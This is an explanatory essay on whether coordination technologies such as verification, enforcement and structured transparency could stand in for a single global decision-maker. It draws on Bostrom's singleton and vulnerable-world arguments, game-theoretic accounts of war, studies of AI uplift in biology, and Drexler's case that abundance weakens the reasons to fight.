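# Coordination technologies as alternatives to a single global decision-maker

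## The singleton and the problems it is meant to solve

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Under his definition, the agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Today's world is instead multipolar, meaning that several independent actors hold power and none can overrule the rest.

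Bostrom thought that some global problems, such as dangerous arms races, may have no solution as long as the world has no single decision-maker. A rival view holds that independent actors can solve these problems themselves if they have good enough tools for finding, checking and enforcing agreements. These tools are called coordination technologies, and they range from satellites used to count another country's missiles to contracts that execute automatically. Which view is right depends largely on why independent actors fail to cooperate, a question that game theorists and political scientists have studied since the 1950s.

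### What a singleton would do

Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a world government, a dictatorship over the whole planet, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a moral code that enforces itself everywhere. A singleton could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might guard a few background conditions and otherwise go unnoticed. A government of all the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. According to Bostrom, the possible forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

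Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could help solve. The first is arms races, which are costly even when no war follows and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. The second is a race to colonise space, which could use up resources that everyone might have shared. Bostrom relies here on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts this outcome if there is no singleton. The third is extreme inequality, which could arise if one state or small group gained a decisive technological lead and used it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Bostrom concedes that the winner might itself become a singleton, but argues that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. The fourth is evolution, where competition can favour traits that lead to terrible outcomes, and a singleton could change which traits succeed.

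The main danger is a bad singleton. When an ordinary state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it or invade, some of its people may leave, foreign inventions arrive, and flourishing neighbours give reformers something to copy. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. "All the eggs are in one basket," as Bostrom puts it, and good enough surveillance might let the singleton last forever. A good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it to lower the risk, but that safeguard depends on the singleton being good. Bostrom also lists the burden of extra bureaucracy and the risks of trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power.

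Even so, he thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form one. His evidence is a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, alliances and international bodies. This is a loose extrapolation, since the alliances and international bodies have neither of a singleton's two powers. He also expects surveillance and reliable lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, and cryptography to make some kinds harder to form.

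The note does not explain in detail why independent actors would fail at these four tasks. A fuller explanation has to come from game theory.

### Two ways to miss a good outcome

In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher described a puzzle at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation studying game theory for possible use in nuclear strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates it with a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker added later. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off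 than if both had stayed silent. An arms race has this structure if each state would most like to be the only one armed, prefers mutual restraint to mutual arming, and least wants to be the only one unarmed.

The stag hunt looks similar, but nobody in it gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. In Rousseau's story, hunters need one another to catch a deer, and a hare tempts one of them away from his post. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, gives a hunter 4 for a share of the stag, 3 for a hare whatever the other hunter does, and 0 for waiting alone for the stag. A hunter may still choose the hare because he doubts that the other will cooperate. With these payoffs, he should go for the stag only if he is more than 75% sure that the other will too.

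The table shows what one player receives in Skyrms's versions of the two games, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 60% chance of another round each time | 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

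In the last row, cooperating means starting out cooperatively and defecting for good once the other player defects. Because future rounds are possible, this is the best reply to a partner who does the same, since it yields 5 and defecting yields 4.5. Repetition has thus turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms stresses that this doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a player still has to trust the partner. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice only if the player thinks the partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

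The two games call for different remedies. In the stag hunt, seeing one another at their posts is enough for the hunters to cooperate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a side that is certain the other will disarm still does better by staying armed, so only a change in the payoffs will help.

Coordination also gets harder as the number of parties grows. Skyrms cites David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If a hunt fails when anyone deserts, and each of ten partners is 95% reliable, the chance that all ten stay is about 60%, which is too low for a cautious hunter with Skyrms's payoffs. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon thinks that two states would easily resolve a stag hunt by talking. This is plausible for two states but much less plausible for fifty.

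Fearon also describes a case in which repeated interaction does not help. Two gunslingers each prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Threatening to stop cooperating in the next round does not deter a gunslinger who expects the other to be dead by then. Without an effective sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to keep the peace. The arms races that worry Bostrom most involve weapons that could decide the contest in a single strike, so they resemble the gunslingers' situation more than that of Hume's neighbours.

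### Why states fight when a deal exists

Fearon himself was trying to explain why wars happen. Fighting destroys things, so for any outcome a war might bring, both sides would do better to agree on a corresponding division beforehand.

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war for it with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1. By fighting, A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both therefore do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 and B the rest. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*A and *c*B, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The result assumes that states don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the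 prize finely.

Fearon then looks for what could keep rational leaders from agreeing on a point in that range. One obstacle is private information. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 while B puts its own at 0.6. A will refuse anything below 0.7 and B anything below 0.5. These demands add up to 1.2, so no division satisfies both. The two sides could settle on one estimate by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight, and each knows that the other does too. Fearon shows in a simple model that an announcement B loses nothing by making changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, because B would make whichever announcement drew the smallest demand, true or not.

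His historical cases show how this happens. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance. Japan could not correct the Russians by talking, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have helped them prevent it. A state can make its signals believable by taking burdensome steps, such as mobilising troops, but these steps may themselves raise the risk of war.

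Private information explains less about war than one might think, according to the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, though the two sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well after a few years of fighting. Private information also doesn't explain Britain's decision to fight in 1939 well. Britain had been unsure of Hitler's aims for years, and it went to war as it became more certain of them, having concluded that it was unwilling to give him what he wanted, so better information would have led it to that decision sooner.

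Fearon's list also includes indivisible stakes, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He finds this explanation less convincing than the others, since states can pay one another, trade one issue against another or take turns. Powell argues that states could allocate even a truly indivisible prize by lottery. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning, the expected payoffs are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. But the loser would still have an army and could fight rather than accept the result. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if it binds the parties. He concludes that there are "two, not three" explanations: information, and the inability to commit.

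### The commitment problem

A commitment problem exists when two sides never make a deal that would benefit both, because at least one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon's central example is a shift in power, which a small calculation can illustrate. The prize is now worth 1 a year for ten years. The winner of a war takes the prize for all the remaining years, and each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. B's chance of winning is 40% this year and 10% from next year on. Both sides know all of this.

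If B fights now, it can expect 40% of ten years' prizes less the cost of war, or 3.9. If it keeps the peace, A can offer it at most the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. From next year B's threat is much weaker. Fighting then would bring B 10% of nine years' prizes less the cost of war, or 0.8, so A will concede only that much. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.8 to B, and B attacks.

Both sides would do better by splitting the prize 60/40 every year than by fighting. A would get 6.0 and B 4.0, compared with 5.9 and 3.9 from war. This split is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. A would be willing to promise it today, but B should not believe the promise, because from next year A would get 5.4 over the nine remaining years by keeping it and 8.2 by breaking it.

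Neither side is mistaken or unusually greedy. B fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even though it doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon says the same of declining powers, and he finds some of this fear in how Germany and Austria viewed Russia in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

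Powell shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides save by avoiding war. In the example, peace saves 0.2, while A's value of fighting rises from 5.9 this year to 8.0 next year. If the shift had been slower, with B's chance of winning falling only to one-third, A could have kept B from fighting by giving it the whole first year's prize.

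A large advantage to whoever strikes first has a similar effect. In the single-prize example, A might win with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if it waits for B to attack. A will then refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.55. No split satisfies both, though both would prefer many splits to a war in which they attack at the same time. Fearon doubts that this alone has often caused wars, since leaders in 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that the advantage of striking first narrows the range of acceptable splits and makes other problems harder to overcome. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build artificial superintelligence, and attributes most of the risk of pre-emptive war to the commitment problem.

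### What would take a singleton's place

A singleton would deal with the commitment problem by enforcing agreements. It could hold A to the 60/40 split because A could not resist it. But founding a singleton raises the same problem. A state that gives up its means of resistance puts itself in B's position. Its chance of winning falls to nearly zero, and nobody will be left to hold the singleton to the terms on which it was created. Bostrom's bad singleton is partly the result of failing to solve this commitment problem before it was created.

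Coordination technologies have to address each cause separately. They can address private information through better bargaining and disclosure, for example with a trusted go-between or a way to prove one's strength without revealing one's plans. Japan needed the latter in 1904. They can address the commitment problem through verification, which checks whether a party does what it agreed to do, and enforcement. Verification alone would not have helped B, which would have seen A break the split in the second year but been too weak to respond. Verification helps when it reveals a breach within what arms controllers call breakout time, the time a violator needs from the start of a breach to gain a decisive advantage. Enforcement has to make a violator lose more from a breach than it gains. In the example A gains 2.8, so its promise becomes a credible commitment once a breach would reliably make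 it lose more than that. Fearon notes that the old diplomatic practice of compensation can also avoid the commitment problem. The rising state gives away or limits some of its new strength, so that the other side never becomes too weak to bargain.

None of this covers wars that start because leaders are deluded, or because rulers benefit from war while their subjects suffer. Fearon sets these causes aside without denying their importance. Bostrom's evolutionary problem also fits the scheme badly, because selection can lead to terrible outcomes for a population without anyone breaking a promise.

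For the rest, whether an arrangement among independent actors can do a singleton's work depends on the answers to five questions. Who can check whether the parties comply? Who enforces the terms, and would it still be in that party's interest to do so when the time came? What happens after a breach, and does the response come before the violator has won? Who is outside the arrangement and free to do what its members have given up? What could end the arrangement, such as an expiry date, a withdrawal or a shift in power like the one that ruined the bargain between A and B?

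## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the limits of voluntary agreement

Fearon and Powell studied bargains between states that know who their rivals are and can negotiate with them. But some dangers might come from people no negotiator could identify. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered inventions that could devastate civilisation under today's political arrangements. He argued that general protection against them would require much better ways to resolve conflicts between states and much closer policing of individuals. The need for policing is a particular problem for anyone who hopes voluntary agreements can replace a singleton, because the most dangerous people would never sign such an agreement.

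### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most of the balls have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning partly harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy, and notes that nobody can put a ball back.

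Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because he could only have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing by telling them why. If the American government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Many cities would have been destroyed before governments banned glass and batteries. In the more hopeful version, people end up living without electricity under constant surveillance.

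Nothing known in 1933 ruled out nuclear weapons that were easy to make. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Nuclear weapons are out of most people's reach because the material is hard to get, and physicists learned this only by investigating.

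The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

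Bostrom uses the term "semi-anarchic default condition" for a world with three features, all of which he finds in the present one. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

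Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would be extremely likely to devastate civilisation. A technology that does more damage per attack can be harder to use and still qualify. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

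In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have the means to devastate civilisation and a strong incentive to use them. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because an attacker could not find all their missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, each explosion could have destroyed enemy warheads over a wider area, and missile launches had been hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. This is Fearon's first-strike advantage in an extreme form, and fear that the other side would strike first could have been enough to start a war.

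A Type-2b vulnerability involves a great many actors who each do a little damage for ordinary reasons. In Bostrom's hypothetical "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and temperatures are on course to rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Bostrom suggests that a harmful practice might tempt half the world's population even if it saved each person less than 1% of their income.

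Type-0 covers pure accidents. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. An accident counts as Type-0 only if the people in charge would go ahead even when fully coordinated, because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks.

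### What agreements between states could fix

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He thinks that the first two could help in particular cases but that only the last two together would protect against most vulnerabilities.

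Of Bostrom's scenarios, "safe first strike" is best suited to an agreement among states. The parties are few and known to one another, and all would be better off if none attacked. Bostrom's solution is to dismantle all nuclear weapons and send in inspectors, or to let a global institution keep an arsenal in case someone cheats. In "worse global warming", states can also agree to regulate their own polluters. Emissions take time to build up, so a state can penalise polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape punishment.

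With "easy nukes", punishment after an attack comes too late, and the threat of it will not deter someone who is willing to die. A treaty could require every state to monitor its own population, but an attacker could work in a state that refused to sign. Bostrom therefore thinks that for a technology of this kind, with the power to kill billions, the world would need policing within states as well as governance above them. In a pure accident, nobody breaks a rule, so an agreement could help only by giving scientists more time to check their calculations and by keeping less cautious groups from going ahead in the meantime.

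The governance Bostrom wants is narrower than a singleton's. It has to settle only the most dangerous disputes, and he allows that either strong multilateral institutions or one dominant superpower might provide it. Agreements that states could be relied on to keep would therefore count. But the arrangement has to work even when states have strong reasons to cheat or stay out. Members of a voluntary agreement can punish a member for cheating, but they cannot accuse a state that never joined of breaking a promise.

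Voluntary agreement is also limited by time, because negotiations can take decades and a state that was ready to sign may change its mind while others hesitate. Bostrom points out that the nuclear powers spent well over $10 trillion on their arsenals during the Cold War and achieved only limited disarmament, although all sides accepted that the danger was real. By contrast, under the Montreal Protocol, which he also mentions, states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These cases suggest that agreement is harder when states think their security is at stake, but two cases are too few to show how often it fails.

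### The arithmetic of small actors

Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37%, so the yearly risk is about 63%. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If only nine actors could cause a catastrophe, each with the same one-in-a-million chance, the yearly risk would be about one in 110,000.

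If a policing regime stops 99% of attempts, the yearly risk falls to about 1%, but this adds up to about 63% over a century. Keeping the risk to about 1% per century would require stopping 99.99% of attempts. Ordinary policing falls far short of this, and Bostrom notes that even well-run states fail to prevent all murders.

The calculation assumes that people act independently. But one attack might inspire others, as Bostrom expects, or the authorities might discover a flaw in the method that stopped everyone at once.

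Reducing the number of people with destructive motives would help less than one might expect. Halving it would cut the yearly risk in the example from 63% to 39%, but the risk over five years would still be 92%. Bostrom makes a related point about technologies that have not been invented yet. Devastating civilisation with one of them could take one attacker, hundreds or many thousands, and nobody knows which. Halving the number of potential attackers matters only if the total falls from just above the number needed to just below it. If the number needed could lie anywhere within a range of three to six powers of ten, halving matters in roughly 5 to 10% of cases, which matches the reduction in risk that Bostrom suggests.

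### The high-tech panopticon

To show what sufficiently reliable policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag constantly uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigation requires them. Other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse.

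Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks falling technology costs may make the $140 price possible, but he does not itemise it. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

Bostrom chose the surveillance system's Orwellian names on purpose and does not recommend building it. It could help a despot suppress a rebellion, or a majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs. But he thinks that waiting for a clear threat might be fatal. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anyone might use it to kill millions, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. One option is to build the system in advance and leave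 most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to use it.

### How many people would do it

Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million chance in the example, and there are reasons to think it is too high. Most terrorists have political aims that destroying civilisation would defeat, and governments can sometimes negotiate with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are probably fewer, and they may lack the skill and allies for a complicated plan. If each of the million people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of acting, the yearly risk would be 0.1%, or about 10% over a century. That risk is still serious, but universal surveillance would be much harder to justify.

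Bostrom's best evidence that some people would cause mass destruction if they could is that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Neither devastated civilisation, but the weapons were hard to get, so their failure is weak evidence about what would happen if such weapons were easy to make. If all eight billion people could cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of trying in a given year, we should expect about eight attempts that year. The belief that few people want to cause a catastrophe is therefore reassuring only while the technology remains difficult to use.

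Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which growing surveillance radicalises more people and so seems to justify still more surveillance.

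He illustrates the effect with fiction and cites scholars of totalitarianism, but he doesn't estimate its size, which matters a great deal. If surveillance stops 99% of attempts but doubles the number of people who make them, the yearly risk in the original example is 2% instead of 1%, still far below 63%. If it stops only half of the attempts and doubles their number, the risk doesn't fall. Bostrom could therefore accept the effect and still defend a nearly perfect system. The objection is much stronger against the partial systems that states are more likely to build, and against any system that radicalises its own officers.

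### Leaving the black ball in the urn

The hypothesis assumes that technological development continues, and one could reject that assumption. Ćirković objects in particular to picturing invention as a random draw. He proposes mapping possible technologies and the links between them, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that researchers can identify and avoid the dangerous branches. He observes that a car mechanic doesn't need to know every part of a car to find the likely fault.

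Bostrom already accepts part of this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, and he recommends not working on some technologies at all, such as laser enrichment of uranium. But he rejects a general halt to invention, which he considers unrealistic and, if permanent, itself a catastrophe.

The people using such a map would also have to be trustworthy, because an accurate guide to the worst inventions would help anyone who wanted to make one. Bostrom warns that the study of risks can itself produce dangerous information. Even if most scientists avoided a dangerous branch, they would face the same problem as other small actors. With enough independent researchers, someone is likely to think that the benefits justify going ahead, a problem Bostrom and two colleagues have called the "unilateralist's curse". Restraint by some can still delay a discovery,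 which is valuable if others use the time to prepare a defence.

### Defence instead of surveillance

How dangerous a technology is depends partly on what surrounds it. Nielsen's example is fire, which is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building laws. Similarly, whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on the immunity people already have. The same invention could therefore be a black ball for one society and a grey ball for another.

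Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life but now doubts it. He is drawn to speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, a policy that Bostrom also supports and calls differential technological development. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, advocates a similar programme called d/acc. Bostrom's examples of protective work in biology include monitoring for disease outbreaks and developing better air filters.

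One advantage of defence over treaties is that a country can install air filters without waiting for its rivals to agree. The main difficulty is paying for it. Nielsen points out that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people who don't pay for it benefit anyway. He suggests taxing technologies that impose risks on others.

Bostrom replies that some weapons may have no adequate defence. He thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons, and in such cases protective research can only buy time. Neither he nor Nielsen can say how common such cases are, because that depends on technologies that do not exist yet.

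States could also control something that every attacker needs. Few people can make nuclear weapons because few can get plutonium or enriched uranium, and states can guard these materials without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests a similar approach for biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, so that individuals couldn't buy the machines themselves. States could then agree on rules for a few companies, which would be far easier to check than rules for millions of individuals. This works as long as what attackers need remains scarce. It would fail in the "easy nukes" scenario, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere.

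### Monitoring that reveals less

If some monitoring of individuals proves necessary, it need not reveal everything they do. An airport scanner can pick out the few bags a guard should open, so the guard does not have to search them all. Cryptographers have developed methods that let police compare encrypted lists of phones that were near several crime scenes and learn only which numbers appear on every list. Both are simple examples of structured transparency, the practice of designing a system so that each user learns only what a particular purpose requires.

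Bostrom proposes safeguards for surveillance. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they legitimately needed. He thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and is somewhat resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

Nielsen goes further and asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could leave people at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, not mathematical proof. He is encouraged that governments have usually designed surveillance with little outside oversight, because this suggests there are obvious improvements to make. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, but seems to have done little harm.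 This is limited comfort because, as Nielsen himself says, Apple does not have life and death power over him.

Structured transparency works best when the designers know exactly what they are looking for, such as a gun in a suitcase. A new black ball might depend on a combination of ordinary activities that no existing rule covers. A narrow search is more likely to miss such a combination, but broadening the search brings the system closer to the panopticon. The permission rules could also fail if the parties who hold the keys collude or a government forces them to cooperate. Bostrom's best answer is that a system designed carefully in calm times would probably be less dangerous than one that a frightened government built in a crisis.

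### How near such a technology is

The worry about individuals is most concrete in biology, because AI systems might give amateurs knowledge that once took years of training to acquire. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety filters known as classifiers.

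On the main measure, four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In a pooled estimate, AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

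These results count against the idea that mid-2025 AI had turned novices into capable virologists. They do not rule out a smaller effect, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also made the work easier than in reality, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately. On the other hand, they had only four hours of training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

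AI models have also improved since then, and the improvements spread quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or force users to keep its safety filters. On Epoch AI's general capability index, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model available in the laboratory trial. The index does not measure laboratory skills, but these scores suggest that AI help of roughly the quality tested in the trial is now beyond any company's control.

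The lag varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Companies that restrict access to a dangerous capability in their best models may therefore have only months before others can download something similar. A treaty that took years to negotiate would come after that period had ended.

Hacking already shows how cheap such a capability can become. In a test that Epoch AI reported later that month, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 took security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 per release. An attack on a browser is far less destructive than what Bostrom has in mind. A software company can also defend its users by delivering fixes faster, whereas a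 vaccine against a new virus takes much longer than a software fix to reach everyone.

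## Drexler's argument that abundance weakens the reasons to fight

Abundance might give people less reason to attack, whereas air filters and controls on DNA synthesis make an attack harder to carry out. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this argument about abundance in a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), and developed it in a 2024 essay with the same title. He thinks AI could expand the world's resources so much that rivals would rather accept a fair share than risk fighting for a larger one.

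Drexler calls a future Paretotopian if it is reachable from the present and would leave almost everyone better off than today, and almost no one worse off. He doesn't claim that scarcity explains every war, since religion, ethnicity and old grievances also drive conflicts, and he expects the effects of past competition for resources to persist even if the competition disappeared. But if both sides would lose a vast expansion of wealth by going to war, the prospect of that wealth widens Fearon's bargaining range.

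### AI as a collection of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued against picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He describes AI systems as products of research and development that perform particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part, with limited time and resources. These tasks can include developing further AI systems, so a large enough collection could do almost anything people asked, and keep improving, without depending on one all-purpose agent. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services" and expects the abundance to come from it.

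This picture matters because one of Bostrom's possible singletons is a superintelligent machine. If Drexler is right, AI can become extremely capable and still be a tool that many states and companies use for their own ends. One of those states could also use it to dominate the rest, and Drexler's report lists the empowerment of bad actors among the risks. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* later reviewed the report in light of large language models. In it, Drexler wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and that people would probably build them, although he knew of no persuasive argument that they were safer or more valuable than services.

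### A pie a thousand times larger

Drexler uses diagrams to model two parties, A and B, dividing a stock of resources. The calculations below apply his assumptions to the case where each party starts with half, but they are not his own.

If two parties hold equal shares of a fixed stock of resources, whatever one gains, the other loses. If the stock grows by 50%, both can gain, but each still has a strong reason to take more than half. A party that takes 90% ends up with 2.7 times its original holding, compared with 1.5 times from an even split, and its rival is left with 30% of what it had. If the stock grows a thousandfold, an even split makes each party a thousand times richer, and a party that gets only a tenth is still 200 times richer.

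These multiples overstate the appeal of a larger share, because an extra dollar usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Drexler therefore values resources by their logarithm, which treats every doubling as equally valuable. Under this measure, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The table shows each share as a multiple of the recipient's original holding and as the number of doublings that multiple represents.

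| Size of the pie | Half, as a multiple | 90%, as a multiple | Half, in doublings | 90%, in doublings | 10%, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| 50% larger | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.58 | 1.43 | −1.74 |
| 1,000 times larger | 1,000 | 1,800 | 9.97 | 10.81 | 7.64 |

With thousandfold growth, most of the value comes from taking part in the expansion at all. Increasing a party's share from a fair half to 90% raises its gain only from 9.97 doublings to 10.81.

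"Greed brings risk," as Drexler said in his talk, because other parties will resist. Suppose that an attempt to take 90% either succeeds or starts a conflict that returns the grabber to where it began. With thousandfold growth, the attempt is better than a fair half only if its chance of success is above 9.97 ÷ 10.81, or 92%. With 50% growth, the threshold is 41%. With a fixed pie, any chance of success is enough, since failure leaves the grabber no worse off.

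### What the logarithm leaves out

Moving from a 50% share to a 90% share adds 0.85 doublings in every row of the table, so on a logarithmic scale growth doesn't make the larger share less attractive. The threshold rises only because a failed grab loses more.

Other assumptions about failure give very different results. If a failed grabber ends up with a tenth of the final pie, the threshold is 73% whether the pie is fixed or grows a thousandfold, so abundance makes no difference. If failure leaves the grabber with 1% of its original holding, the threshold is 89% with a fixed pie, and thousandfold growth raises it only to 95%. Abundance discourages a grab most when failure would stop the expansion without ruining the grabber. A war that destroyed factories and power stations might have that effect, but a secret attempt to pull ahead in technology might fail and leave both economies growing.

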